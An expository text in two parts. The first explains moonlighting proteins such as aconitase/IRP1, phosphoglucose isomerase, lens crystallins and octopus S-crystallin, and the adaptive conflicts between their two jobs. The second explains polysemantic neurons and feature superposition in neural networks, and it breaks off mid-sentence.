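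Many proteins work in assemblies of several chains, and changing the assembly can expose a hidden surface. Glyceraldehyde 3-phosphate dehydrogenase, which some geckos use in their lenses, breaks down sugar as a group of four chains. Under stress, the group can separate into single chains that enter the nucleus and influence transcription. Because the assembly and the location change together, it is hard to attribute the new function to either change alone.

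Changes in assembly may be less closely tied to moonlighting than such examples suggest. *Structural variability of multifunctional proteins* (Abrusán and Zelezniak, 2025) compared 196 protein families that include a known moonlighting protein with 3,985 that do not. If new functions usually required new assemblies, assemblies should vary more within the moonlighting families, but the study found little or no difference. It concludes that moonlighting proteins mostly use variation in assembly that already exists.

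A few proteins even refold. Part of the bacterial protein RfaH changes from a bundle of spirals into a barrel of flat strands, which turns the protein from a regulator of transcription into a regulator of translation. Cedano and colleagues found that 13 of 186 human moonlighting proteins (7 per cent) refold in this way, compared with 0.3 per cent of other human proteins. But biologists have to study a protein closely to discover either property, so the best-studied proteins are more likely to be known to have both.

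The concentration of a small molecule can also determine which job a protein does. Thymidylate synthase makes a component of DNA, but it can also bind to its own messenger RNA and block translation. The molecules the enzyme acts on prevent it from binding to the RNA, so when they are plentiful, the cell can keep making the enzyme. Aconitase responds to iron in a similar way.

### Aconitase: an enzyme that becomes a regulator

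Aconitase converts citrate into isocitrate, a step in the cycle of reactions by which cells get energy from food. Mammals have one version in the mitochondria and another in the cytosol. The cytosolic version needs a cluster of four iron and four sulphur atoms in its active site to catalyse the reaction. When it loses the cluster, it becomes iron regulatory protein 1 (IRP1), which helps control how much iron the cell absorbs and stores.

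When a cell runs short of iron, more of its aconitase molecules lack their iron-sulfur cluster. These molecules, called IRP1 in this form, open up and bind to hairpin-shaped stretches of certain messenger RNAs. *Metabolic Enzymes Enjoying New Partnerships as RNA-Binding Proteins* explains that the effect depends on the hairpin's position. The RNA for ferritin, a protein that stores iron, has a hairpin before the instructions for the protein, and IRP1 blocks translation there. The RNA for the transferrin receptor, which brings iron into the cell, has hairpins after the instructions. IRP1 protects this RNA from breakdown, so the cell makes more of the receptor.

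The cell therefore stores less iron and takes in more. Once iron is plentiful, the cell can rebuild the cluster, and the protein works as an enzyme again.

Oxidation can also remove the cluster, and does so in stages. *Involvement of the Iron Regulatory Protein from Eisenia andrei Earthworms* describes an intermediate form with three iron atoms that neither binds RNA nor works as an enzyme.

The two functions use overlapping surfaces. *Structure of dual function iron regulatory protein 1 complexed with ferritin IRE-RNA* reports a crystal structure in which the opened protein is L-shaped and binds the hairpin at two places about 3 nanometres apart, with around a dozen bonds at each. When it works as an enzyme, the protein is more closed, and part of the RNA-binding surface lies inside the cleft around the cluster.

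One molecule therefore cannot do both jobs at once. *Thermodynamic and Kinetic Analyses of Iron Response Element (IRE)-mRNA Binding* describes the two activities as mutually exclusive. But a cell contains many copies of the protein, so some can process citrate while others bind RNA. The iron supply changes how many do each job.

### Phosphoglucose isomerase: an enzyme that becomes a signal

Phosphoglucose isomerase catalyses the second step of sugar breakdown, in which glucose-6-phosphate becomes fructose-6-phosphate. Outside the cell, it acts as a signal to other cells. Researchers studying the survival of nerve cells called it neuroleukin, and those studying the movement of tumour cells called it autocrine motility factor, because they did not at first realise that they were working on the same protein.

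Inside the cell, two chains pair up, and each active site includes amino acids from both. Some of the protein leaves the cell. Outside, there is little glucose-6-phosphate for it to convert, but it can bind to receptors on other cells, which respond as they would to a growth factor. Espinosa-Cantú and colleagues report that single chains help several kinds of nerve cell, including embryonic spinal neurons, to survive, and that this effect does not depend on catalysis.

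It is less clear whether signalling uses the same surface as catalysis. If signalling does not require catalysis, the receptor could recognise a separate part of the protein. However, *Moonlight functions of glycolytic enzymes in cancer* reports that an inhibitor of the enzyme also blocks its effects on cell movement and cell death. The inhibitor might cover part of the surface that the receptor recognises, or it might change the protein's shape elsewhere. Either could block signalling even if signalling needs no catalysis, so this result alone does not show that the two surfaces overlap.

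The body can use both functions at once because some copies of the protein break down sugar inside cells while others carry signals outside. A single molecule probably cannot do both at once, because the signal that supports nerve cells comes from a single chain outside the cell, while the enzyme works as a pair of chains and its substrate is inside the cell.

### Why second functions are easy to miss

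Biologists have found most second functions by accident. A test for aconitase measures how quickly a sample converts citrate, so it doesn't detect RNA binding. It could even mislead, because working IRP1 without its cluster would look like inactive enzyme. Mani and colleagues add that researchers studying a new protein usually look for one function rather than all of them. A second function may also need a partner or a compartment that is missing from the test tube.

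Deleting the gene is a broader test, but another protein may compensate. Mice without IRP1 survive because a related protein, IRP2, does much of the same regulatory work. Mice that lack both proteins die as early embryos, so deleting IRP1 alone would make it look less important than it is.

Researchers discovered IRP1's two functions in the opposite order, starting with regulation. *The indispensable role of mammalian iron sulfur proteins in function and regulation* describes how a team captured the protein using a column with the RNA hairpins attached. They then found that its sequence resembled that of mitochondrial aconitase, especially at the active site.

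However, such comparisons cannot reliably predict a second function. In the yeast *Hansenula polymorpha*, the enzyme pyruvate carboxylase also helps to assemble another enzyme, alcohol oxidase. Huberts and van der Klei report that baker's yeast has two pyruvate carboxylases about 80 per cent identical to this one, but that neither can do the second job. The pyruvate carboxylase of a third yeast, *Pichia pastoris*, can do the second job, although it is no more similar to the *H. polymorpha* enzyme.

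A few amino acid changes can give a protein a second function. GroEL helps other proteins fold in bacteria. In one bacterial species that lives in the saliva of antlions, insect larvae that hunt other insects, GroEL also paralyses insects. This species' GroEL differs from the *E. coli* version by only 11 amino acids. When researchers changed four amino acids in the *E. coli* protein to match, it became toxic too.

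Broader searches can reduce the reliance on luck. Jeffery describes one that tested many proteins at once and found that an enzyme also binds DNA. One sign of a second function is that a protein is far more abundant than its known job requires, as ε-crystallin was in the duck's lens. MoonLitDB, a newer database, uses language models to extract reports of second functions from published papers, but comes with advice to check the originals.

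The MoonProt database contained more than 200 moonlighting proteins in 2014 and more than 500 by version 3.0, released in November 2020 and still the latest version listed by Database Commons, a catalogue of biological databases. Abrusán and Zelezniak combined MoonProt with another database to assemble a set of 759 proteins, though some are only predicted to moonlight. They cite estimates ranging from 3 per cent to more than 30 per cent of human proteins. With a range that wide, the number of catalogued proteins mainly reflects how thoroughly biologists have searched. Huberts and van der Klei suspect that yeast supplies so many examples because researchers have studied it so thoroughly.

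### Could the second functions be laboratory artefacts?

Some reported second functions may well be mistakes. Many involve an enzyme from inside the cell that is found on the cell's surface, a location that *Moonlighting Proteins at the Candidal Cell Surface* calls "unauthorized". But dying cells spill their contents, and the enzymes that break down sugar are so abundant that some could stick to neighbouring cells. The antibodies researchers use to locate a protein can also bind to the wrong one, and laboratory-grown cells may send proteins to the wrong place. Abrusán and Zelezniak suggest both of these last two problems as possible reasons why a large atlas of protein locations showed no clear difference between moonlighting and other proteins.

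Mani and colleagues agree that finding a protein in an unexpected location is only a hint of moonlighting, because the protein might be doing its usual job there. Researchers need to show that it does something different in the new place and that the organism benefits under natural conditions. Binding in a test tube is not enough, particularly if the experiment used far more protein than a cell contains.

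The strongest evidence that one protein does both jobs comes from mutations that remove one function and leave the other intact. Some mutants of the pyruvate carboxylase of *Hansenula polymorpha* cannot catalyse its reaction but still help assemble alcohol oxidase, while others catalyse the reaction but cannot help with assembly. Similarly, a mutant cytochrome c can carry electrons but cannot bind Apaf-1, and cytochrome c that cannot carry electrons can still trigger cell death. Contamination could not easily explain these results, because the function that is lost depends on how the protein itself was altered.

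An experiment that disables only one of a protein's two functions gives weaker but still useful evidence. Moss plants that lack the gene for presenilin, part of a protein-cutting enzyme, grow abnormally. Huberts and van der Klei report that an inactive form of presenilin restores normal growth, and that even an inactive human version works. Presenilin must therefore do something in the moss besides cutting other proteins, although the experiment does not show exactly what.

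Some catalogued proteins have not passed the test in both directions. MoonProt requires published experimental evidence for each function, but not proof that the functions are independent, which Mani and colleagues describe as the ideal. Huberts and van der Klei also mark some proteins in their list as lacking conclusive proof.

A stricter rule would also exclude some real cases, because two functions can depend on the same amino acid. Peroxiredoxins use a particular cysteine to break down harmful peroxides. Under severe stress, that cysteine becomes oxidized, which stops the enzyme from breaking down peroxides and makes its chains join into large assemblies that protect other proteins from damage. A mutation that removed the cysteine could disable both functions, even though they are different and the cell needs both.

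## When the two jobs of one protein conflict

A single mutation could disable both functions of a peroxiredoxin, because both depend on the same cysteine. A mutation can also improve one function of a protein with two functions but worsen the other. Biologists call this adaptive conflict.

A protein's two jobs can conflict even when it does them in different tissues. A promoter mutation can affect the lens alone, but a mutation that makes the duck's lens protein less likely to clump also alters the enzyme in its heart, because the two are the same protein. Similarly, a change to a neuron's activation affects every readout that uses it.

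Natural selection acts on the whole animal. Suppose a mutation raises a bird's chance of surviving to breed by 2 per cent by improving the lens, but lowers it by 3 per cent by weakening the heart. The mutation will tend to disappear. If the percentages were reversed, it would tend to spread, and the bird's descendants would have a slightly worse heart enzyme.

*Multifunctional Proteins and "Gene Sharing"* argues that one gene can serve two functions indefinitely if they don't interfere with each other, and that many enzyme crystallins seem to have done so for very long periods. Even without a conflict, the second job changes which mutations survive. Parts of the protein that used to vary freely may start to matter, and parts that had hardly changed for hundreds of millions of years may come under pressure to change. The chapter mentions this as a proposed reason why lactate dehydrogenase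 B has evolved at different speeds in different orders of birds.

### Two amino acids in ε-crystallin

Vertebrate lactate dehydrogenase generally has asparagine at position 114 and phenylalanine at position 118. Most species that use the enzyme as ε-crystallin have glycine, the smallest amino acid, at both positions, according to *The Gene Recruitment of Enzymes as Crystallins*. The two positions are close together on the protein's surface, on a helix that runs across the top of the active site. Phenylalanine is bulky, so it forms an exposed, water-repelling bump on each of the enzyme's four chains. The duck's protein has a flat patch there.

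Water-repelling bumps on neighbouring molecules can stick together, which is dangerous in a lens packed with protein. Wistow infers that the glycines removed a place where clumping could start. He doubts that they help the enzyme, because they have never appeared in vertebrates that do not use the enzyme as a crystallin. But the duck's heart has the altered enzyme too, and apparently works well with it.

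The chimney swift and Anna's hummingbird are exceptions. They have plenty of ε-crystallin, but theirs still has asparagine and phenylalanine. Both birds use energy quickly, the swift by chasing insects at high speed for much of its life and the hummingbird by hovering at flowers. Wistow suggests that selection has preserved the original sequence because even a slightly less effective enzyme would harm them too much.

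If so, their lenses should have needed some other remedy for clumping, and both lenses are unusual. The swift lens has no detectable δ-crystallin, a protein abundant in the lenses of almost every other bird, and the hummingbird lens has much less of it than most. Wistow proposes that unaltered lactate dehydrogenase interacts harmfully with δ-crystallin when a lens contains a lot of both. On this account, ducks solved the problem by changing the enzyme, swifts solved it by giving up δ-crystallin, and chickens avoided it by no longer making large amounts of the enzyme in the lens.

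This account is an inference from comparing species, and it has weak points. Swifts and hummingbirds belong to the same order, so they may count as only one example if they inherited both peculiarities from a common ancestor. The barn swallow offers some support for the account, because it hunts much as a swift does but has the usual amount of δ-crystallin. Catching insects in flight therefore does not by itself explain the swift's lack of it.

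The evidence that the glycines harm the enzyme also depends on when they arose. Crocodilians share the change at position 118, so Wistow places the changes before birds and crocodilians separated. If so, the ancestors of chickens and swifts must have reverted to the original sequence, which suggests that it makes a better enzyme. But the glycines could have arisen separately in several lineages. Repeated origins would strengthen the case that they benefit the lens, but weaken the case that they do harm in the heart, because there would have been no reversions.

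In *epsilon-crystallin from duck eye lens*, Berr, Wassenberg and colleagues (2000) put the original amino acids back into the duck's protein at positions 115 and 119 in their numbering. Such mutants can reveal differences in catalysis or stability, but only an experiment on living birds could establish whether those differences affect the heart or cloud the lens.

Berr and colleagues also found that the duck enzyme's groups of four chains separate into pairs far more readily than those of other vertebrates, with a dissociation constant of 0.22 micromoles per litre. How much this matters would depend on the enzyme's concentration. By the rough estimate given earlier, a lens in which ε-crystallin makes up 10 per cent of the protein has about 500 micromoles of chains per litre, and only about 2 per cent of them would be in separate pairs. In a tissue with a hundredth as much of the enzyme, the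 share would be about 19 per cent. A lens could therefore tolerate this looseness better than a tissue with less of the enzyme. However, Berr and colleagues compared whole proteins, so their result does not show that the two glycines cause the looseness.

### Two genes for δ-crystallin

Gene duplication can resolve adaptive conflict. Once an animal has two copies of the gene, one can adapt to the lens while the other continues to encode a good enzyme. This seems to have happened with δ-crystallin.

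The ancestor of δ-crystallin is argininosuccinate lyase, an enzyme that splits argininosuccinate into arginine and fumarate. In chickens and ducks, the genes for the inactive δ1 and the enzymatically active δ2 lie side by side on the chromosome. The two proteins are 91 per cent identical in the chicken and 94 per cent identical in the duck.

The chicken has largely divided the two jobs between its two genes, while the duck has not. A chicken's lens contains mostly δ1 and has very little enzyme activity for a tissue with so much of the protein. A duck's lens contains large amounts of both δ1 and δ2, and even a crude extract of it had a quarter of the activity of the purified human enzyme.

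Biologists nevertheless first used the term "gene sharing" for δ-crystallin, before they had worked out the differences between species. The protein is still a standard example. Espinosa-Cantú and colleagues, for instance, describe the δ-crystallin of birds and reptiles as exactly the same chain as the enzyme. This is true of δ2 in the duck, but not of δ1, the main form in a chicken's lens.

Wistow thinks an early reptile recruited the enzyme to the lens when only one gene encoded it, and that the gene duplicated later. The ostrich, a very distant relative of the duck, also has high enzyme activity in its lens, which suggests that the ancestors of modern birds used both copies in the lens and that most lineages later stopped using δ2 there. The tuatara, a reptile from an ancient lineage, may still have only one gene for it. All the fragments of its δ-crystallin that Wistow's group examined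 seemed to come from one sequence, closer to δ2 than to δ1. But a protein sample could miss a second gene, so he called for a study of the animal's DNA.

The separation is incomplete even at the level of molecules. The protein works in groups of four chains, and *Characterization and enzyme activity of argininosuccinate lyase/delta-crystallin of the embryonic duck lens* found every possible combination of δ1 and δ2. If a cell made equal amounts of each and they joined at random, only one group in sixteen would be entirely δ2. Each active site takes parts from different chains, as *The interaction of Glu294 at the subunit interface* explains, so an inactive chain can impair a working one. This could be one reason for birds to keep δ1 out of tissues that need the enzyme.

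Other proteins may have gone through the same stages without leaving evidence of them. Cattle and some monkeys digest bacteria in their stomachs with lysozymes, enzymes that elsewhere in the body defend against infection at neutral pH. Wistow imagines a single lysozyme that at first did both jobs, though poorly in the acid stomach. Mutations that improved it there would soon have made it worse at its original job, so the shared stage would have been short. Lenses seem to allow longer periods of sharing, so biologists can still find living species at each stage.

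### The dispute over position 89

Working forms of argininosuccinate lyase have histidine at position 89. In chickens and ducks, δ1 has glutamine there. When researchers made this change in the human enzyme, its activity fell by more than 90 per cent, so a single mutation seemed to explain most of the difference between δ1 and δ2.

In *Biochemical characterization of crystallins from pigeon lenses*, Chiou, Hung and Lin (1992) measured less than 0.001 units of activity per milligram in the pigeon's δ-crystallin, compared with 0.23 in the duck's, even though the pigeon gene sequence they obtained had histidine at position 89. They suspected that the important difference was two extra amino acids near the start of the duck's active protein, which were missing from the pigeon and chicken sequences.

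Wistow replied that they might have sequenced the wrong gene. Their method, which makes many copies of a piece of DNA, could have picked up the pigeon's δ2 even if most of the protein in the lens was δ1. A more serious problem with their own explanation is that only the duck has the extra pair. Other animals' versions of the enzyme, including the chicken's δ2, work without it.

Later experiments narrowed the search but did not identify a single position. Sampaleanu, Davidson and colleagues divided δ1 and δ2 into their three structural sections and built five hybrids (*Domain exchange experiments in duck d‐crystallins*, 1999). Only the first section of δ2 was crucial for restoring activity to δ1. X-ray structures published in 2001 showed that δ1 still had all the amino acids thought to carry out the reaction, according to the Protein Data Bank summary, *Crystal Structure of Wild Type Turkey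 Delta 1 Crystallin (Eye Lens Protein)*. Two loops in the first section of δ1 had a different shape from those in δ2, so the researchers proposed that δ1 could no longer bind argininosuccinate.

Tsai and colleagues tested this in 2004 by giving δ1 the δ2 version of every amino acid that differed in the two loops. They number the second loop from 74 to 89, so it appears to include the disputed position. According to Proteopedia's *Crystal structure of a duck-delta-crystallin-1 double loop mutant (DLM)*, the loops had nearly the same shape as in δ2, but the protein was still inactive and did not detectably bind argininosuccinate. So at least some of the five remaining differences in the first section must matter.

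These findings are compatible. Changing position 89 can badly damage a working enzyme, but changing it back may not restore activity to a protein that has since acquired other damage. Such damage could also leave a pigeon δ1 inactive even if it has histidine at position 89.

Linking the loss of activity to conflict is harder. Because δ2 still supplied the enzyme, mutations could have disabled δ1 without being selected against. Wistow's best evidence for selection comes from gene conversion, in which neighbouring genes copy stretches of sequence from each other. This has kept δ1 and δ2 more similar to each other within a species than either is to its counterpart in another species, but it has not erased the difference at position 89 in chickens or ducks. Glutamine may therefore be useful there. The position is on the surface near the active site, where glutamine might improve the protein's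 contact with other structures in the lens. The lost activity would then be a side effect. Duck lenses tolerate the active enzyme, so there was probably little selection against the activity itself.

If δ1 did adapt to the lens, it did not become more stable. Sampaleanu and colleagues estimated that unfolding takes about 57 kilocalories per mole for δ1, 63 for δ2 and 71 for the human enzyme. They had not expected this order, and they speculate that a slightly less stable structure interacts better with surrounding proteins and water.

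### Restoring an octopus enzyme

The lenses of squid and octopuses provide more direct evidence of a trade-off. Their S-crystallins descend from glutathione S-transferase (GST), an enzyme that attaches a small molecule called glutathione to harmful chemicals. The gene duplicated repeatedly, and one squid species has 24 different S-crystallins. *Evolution of Mollusc Lens Crystallins* (Piatigorsky, 2008) reports that all but one lack enzyme activity.

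In *Structure of a Highly Active Cephalopod S-crystallin Mutant*, Tan, Cheng and colleagues (2016) compared an octopus S-crystallin made in bacteria with the GST from an octopus's digestive gland. The lens protein carried out its reaction about 700 times more slowly but appeared to bind glutathione 43 times more tightly. It also resisted heat better with glutathione attached and was less likely to clump. They conclude that glutathione acts as a support for the lens protein. A working enzyme would be unsuitable because it would keep joining its glutathione to other chemicals and releasing the product.

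They then tried to reverse part of the protein's evolution. Sequence comparisons had suggested that four changes, at positions 100, 101, 104 and 108, weakened the enzyme. Restoring the GST amino acids at all four positions made the reaction 23 times faster. The protein's efficiency, which also depends on how well it binds the test chemical, rose 518-fold. The melting temperatures below are the temperatures at which half the protein has unfolded.

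| Protein | Reactions per second | Melting temperature without glutathione | Melting temperature with glutathione |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octopus S-crystallin | 0.24 | 48.2 °C | 55.2 °C |
| S-crystallin, positions 100 and 101 restored | 14.1 | 41.5 °C | 41.9 °C |
| S-crystallin, all four positions restored | 5.6 | 39.2 °C | 39.9 °C |
| Octopus GST | 173.6 | 54.8 °C | 56.5 °C |
| GST altered to resemble S-crystallin | 1.45 | 42.4 °C | 41.7 °C |

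Restoring the four amino acids lowered the melting temperature by 9 °C and removed almost all the protection from glutathione. This result, from an experiment on the protein itself, is what adaptive conflict predicts. Tan and colleagues suggest that a trade-off between activity and stability was a major force in the evolution of the lens.

The table also shows that an enzyme can be both fast and stable, so the trade-off is not general. Octopus GST is by far the most active protein listed, and it is more stable than S-crystallin even with glutathione present. The conflict appears when someone puts a few of GST's amino acids into S-crystallin, which has adapted to the lens in other ways, including by gaining an extra loop that helps to hold glutathione. The reverse experiment had a similar result. Tan and colleagues gave GST the loop and four changes modelled on S-crystallin, and it lost more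 than 99 per cent of its activity without gaining any protection from glutathione.

The tests may also overstate what the restored protein would lose in an animal. They used 1 millimole of glutathione per litre, while animal lenses contain 2 to 10. The protein with four restored positions reached half its top speed at 6.5 millimoles per litre. If that figure is a fair guide to binding, about 13 per cent of the molecules held glutathione during the test, but about 60 per cent would at 10 millimoles per litre.

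Some S-crystallins may have kept more of the old function. One, SL18, still has the GST amino acids at positions 100 and 101. To imitate it, Tan and colleagues restored those two amino acids in the octopus protein, which made the reaction 59 times faster. They take this as evidence that some modern S-crystallins are active and may help protect other lens proteins, though they did not test SL18 itself.

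### One mutation and two diseases

Some mutations in a shared protein help neither function. R120G, one of the αB-crystallin mutations that cause both cataract and muscle disease, replaces the surface arginine at position 120 with glycine. Wistow identifies the muscle disease as myofibrillar myopathy. One inherited copy of the mutation is enough to cause the disorder.

Damage in two tissues does not by itself prove that the mutation disrupted two separate functions, as phenylketonuria illustrates. R120G might cause both diseases by weakening αB-crystallin's ability to keep damaged proteins from clumping, which is useful in both tissues. Or it might also disrupt a second function, the close packing that keeps the lens clear.

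Another mutation in the same gene deletes a single DNA letter and is associated only with cataract. Part of the protein may matter more in the lens than in muscle. But the lens also clouds easily, and muscle may tolerate a defective protein better.

Duplication limits this kind of damage too. αA- and αB-crystallin come from an ancient duplication, and αA has since become largely confined to the lens. Wistow lists three mutations that replace surface arginines in αA, and they cause cataract without the muscle disease.

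Mutations that stop a protein with two functions from folding may do the most harm, because both functions depend on the fold. In inherited deficiency of phosphoglucose isomerase, most mutations affect only the protein's work as an enzyme, and patients' red blood cells break down. Severe cases also involve muscle weakness and intellectual disability. Espinosa-Cantú and colleagues report a suggestion that the mutations in these cases prevent correct folding, so the protein can neither break down sugar nor support nerve cells.

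## How one neuron or layer carries several features

Some neurons in trained networks are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features, much as some proteins do unrelated jobs. In 2017, Olah and colleagues described a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to two kinds of animal face and also to car bodies. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) quotes their description and gives a 2016 paper as the earliest report found of such a neuron in machine learning.

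The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, also require that some readout can recover each feature's value to a stated accuracy, without which the overlapping directions would be useless as storage.

Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, while superposition is a claim about feature directions. A layer with more features than neurons must have some polysemantic neurons, but neurons can be polysemantic even when no feature directions overlap.

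### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores one feature in each. The first feature has the direction (1, 0) and the second has (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). If the first feature has the value 3 and the second has the value 1, the neurons' activations are now (1.41, 2.83). Both neurons respond to both features, but projecting the activations onto the two directions still recovers the original values.

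0.71 × 1.41 + 0.71 × 2.83 ≈ 3

−0.71 × 1.41 + 0.71 × 2.83 ≈ 1

The rotation loses no information, because the two directions are still at right angles. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rotation to explain why it defines superposition by the angles between feature directions rather than by what the neurons respond to.

In some layers, the individual neurons have no special importance. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out that rotating a word embedding, the list of numbers with which a model represents a word, and undoing the rotation in the weights that follow would leave the network's behavior unchanged. This is no longer true if each neuron's value passes separately through a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training then somewhat favors lining features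 up with neurons, although they often don't line up.

### Where interference comes from

In the standard model of a layer, the activations are a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's current value.

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + … = Σ fᵢwᵢ

Here h is the vector of activations, fᵢ is the value of feature i, and wᵢ is its direction, an arrow of length one. To read the first feature, take the dot product of h with w₁. Since w₁ · w₁ = 1, this gives:

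w₁ · h = f₁ + f₂(w₁ · w₂) + f₃(w₁ · w₃) + …

The first term is the value we want, and the rest is interference from other active features. Each of these adds its own value multiplied by the dot product of its direction and the direction we are reading. Perpendicular directions don't interfere, because their dot product is zero, but a layer can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions.

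Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with colours. They place red, green and blue in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, so any two directions have a dot product of −0.5. Pure red then gives readings of 1 for red and −0.5 for the other two, and ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros. An equal mixture of red and green gives 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which identifies the right colours at half strength. But equal amounts of all three cancel out, so white has the same activations as black and no readout can distinguish them. The arrangement therefore works only if no colour contains all three.

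In a wide layer, the overlaps can be much smaller. By the Welch bound, at least one pair among n directions in m dimensions must have a dot product of at least √((n − m) / (m(n − 1))) in absolute value. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, that is about 0.03. One active feature with this overlap would hardly disturb the reading of another. A hundred such features could add up to an error of 3 if their interference all had the same sign. If the signs were random, most of the interference would cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.3.

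Reading a feature along a direction other than its own can also reduce interference. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives the example of a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature whose directions overlap. Suppose cat is (1, 0) and happy is (0.6, 0.8). If a text has both features at 1, its activations are (1.6, 0.8), and reading along the cat direction gives 1.6 instead of 1. A readout with the weights (1, −0.75) is at right angles to happy and gives exactly 1. But when there are more features than dimensions, no set of linear readouts can remove all the interference.

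Interference can also make a network easier to fool. An attacker who slightly changes many overlapping features at once can cause a large error in the value read for one feature. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to these attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Shi and colleagues describe later experiments in which none of 1,000 attacks on a small network succeeded once it was wide enough for every feature to have its own dimension. For large image-recognition networks, the evidence so far is only a correlation.

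### Two features in one dimension

A small example adapted from Shi and colleagues shows why training can produce superposition even though interference does harm. Two independent features each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the layer that represents them has only one dimension. The features have opposite directions, so h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) is the readout for the first feature, and ReLU(−h) is the readout for the second.

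| f₁ | f₂ | Probability | h | Reading of f₁ | Reading of f₂ | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | p² | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The readings are wrong only when both features are active, because the features then cancel and neither is detected. This happens with probability p² and gives a squared error of 1 for each feature, so the expected squared error is 2p².

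The alternative is to give the whole dimension to the first feature and guess the second. The best constant guess is the feature's mean, p, and the expected squared error is then its variance, p(1 − p). If each feature is active on 1 per cent of inputs, sharing costs 0.0002 and the dedicated dimension costs 0.0099, about fifty times as much. Sharing has the lower cost when:

2p² < p(1 − p), which simplifies to p < 1/3

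Shi and colleagues put the threshold at one half because they compare sharing with a cruder alternative that always guesses zero for the missing feature. The threshold also depends on the readout. If the readout returned the best possible guess when h = 0, instead of always returning zero, sharing would be better at every p between 0 and 1 except one half, where the two arrangements would tie.

The advantage disappears if the readout has to be linear. Each feature has variance v = p(1 − p). The features are independent, so h has variance 2v and covariance v with f₁. The best linear prediction of f₁ from h therefore has slope v/(2v) = 1/2 and explains v²/(2v) = v/2 of the variance, which is exactly half, however rare the features are. The same is true of f₂, so the two linear readouts leave a total error of v/2 + v/2 = p(1 − p), the same as storing one feature and guessing the other.

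Because h mixes the two features symmetrically, a linear readout for the first falls below zero when only the second is active, and it can't set that negative value to zero as ReLU does. A researcher who tested this layer with a linear probe might conclude that it represented both features poorly, even though a simple nonlinear readout recovers them almost perfectly when they are rare.

### The toy models of 2022

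Elhage and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, showed that training produces such arrangements by itself. They trained small networks to compress a list of features into a narrower layer and then reconstruct the list using ReLU. In one experiment, they gave a two-dimensional layer five features of different importance and varied how often the features were zero.

When the features were usually active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, it stored the four most important as two pairs of opposites, with each pair working like the example above. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a positive dot product of about 0.31, so ReLU alone can't remove their interference. Subtracting a small amount from every reading before applying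 ReLU can help, but it also weakens the real signals.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes such arrangements by the fraction of a dimension that each feature occupies. If every feature's direction has length one, this fraction is 1 divided by the sum of the squared dot products of the feature's direction with every direction, including its own. A feature at right angles to all the others gets a whole dimension. Each feature in an opposite pair gets 1/(1 + 1), or a half, and each of five features arranged in a regular pentagon gets two fifths. The fractions cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions.

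That study used a different toy model, in which the most important features each got a whole dimension and the least important got none. Features in between could share a dimension, but only if their values had a kurtosis above 3. Kurtosis measures how much of a quantity's variation comes from rare, extreme values, and it is 3 for a bell curve. A feature that is either 0 or 1 meets the condition if it is active on less than about 21 per cent of inputs. In both models, then, rare features are more likely to share dimensions, though the threshold depends on the model.

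Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks may behave like noisy versions of much larger networks in which every feature has its own neuron. They added that they did not know how much of what they saw in toy models would carry over to real networks.

### How wide a layer has to be

According to work published in 2026, whether a layer can hold a set of features depends mainly on how many are active at once, k, and on the kind of readout. The total number of features, n, matters much less.

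| Readout | Inputs it must read correctly | Width that is enough, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed linear readout | Every combination of k active features | k² log n |
| One fixed linear readout | Typical combinations | k log n |
| A search for the fewest active features | Every combination | k log(n/k) |

Garg and colleagues proved the first result and showed that no choice of directions and linear readouts could do much better, so the square of k is unavoidable. It arises when all the interference has the same sign. In m dimensions, two directions typically overlap by around 1/√m, so k active features can cause an error of up to k/√m. Keeping this error below a fixed limit requires m to grow with k². When the signs are random, the error is only about √k/√m, and m needs to grow in proportion to k.

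Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, made the second argument precise for directions chosen at random. Without other noise, a layer is wide enough if:

m ≥ (2k/ε²) × ln(2n/δ)

Here ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. With a million features, 20 of them active, an error limit of 0.5 and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the formula gives about 3,060 dimensions. Doubling the number of active features to 40 would double the number of dimensions needed.

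A readout can achieve the third result, a classical one, by searching for the sparsest set of features that would produce the observed activations. But this search takes repeated calculation, and a neuron in the next layer normally has only one step.

Garg and colleagues report that adding ReLU to a linear readout does little to improve the worst case. The example of two features in one dimension worked only because of ReLU, but its readouts still failed whenever both features were active, and a worst-case guarantee has to cover that input however rare it is. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found the same gap for readouts with ReLU. Ignoring constants, a layer of 10,000 dimensions with well-spread directions can handle every combination of up to 100 active features. If the active features are chosen at random from a million, it can handle around 700.

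Training may not produce a layer that holds all the features, even if one can be designed. In the toy model of *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a trained layer represents every feature only if its width exceeds a critical value, which rises with the average number of features active at once.

### Why computing costs more than storing

A network also has to combine the features it stores, for example to detect that a text is both in French and about law. This operation is called AND, because its output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Shi and colleagues describe a counting argument by Adler and Shavit (2024) that shows why computing AND takes a lot of a network's capacity.

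Suppose a network of a certain size must be able to produce a million different ANDs in any order we choose. Each order requires a different setting of the weights, and there are so many orders that specifying one takes about 18.5 million bits. A single block of weights connecting m neurons to m others has m² weights. If each weight holds 8 bits, then:

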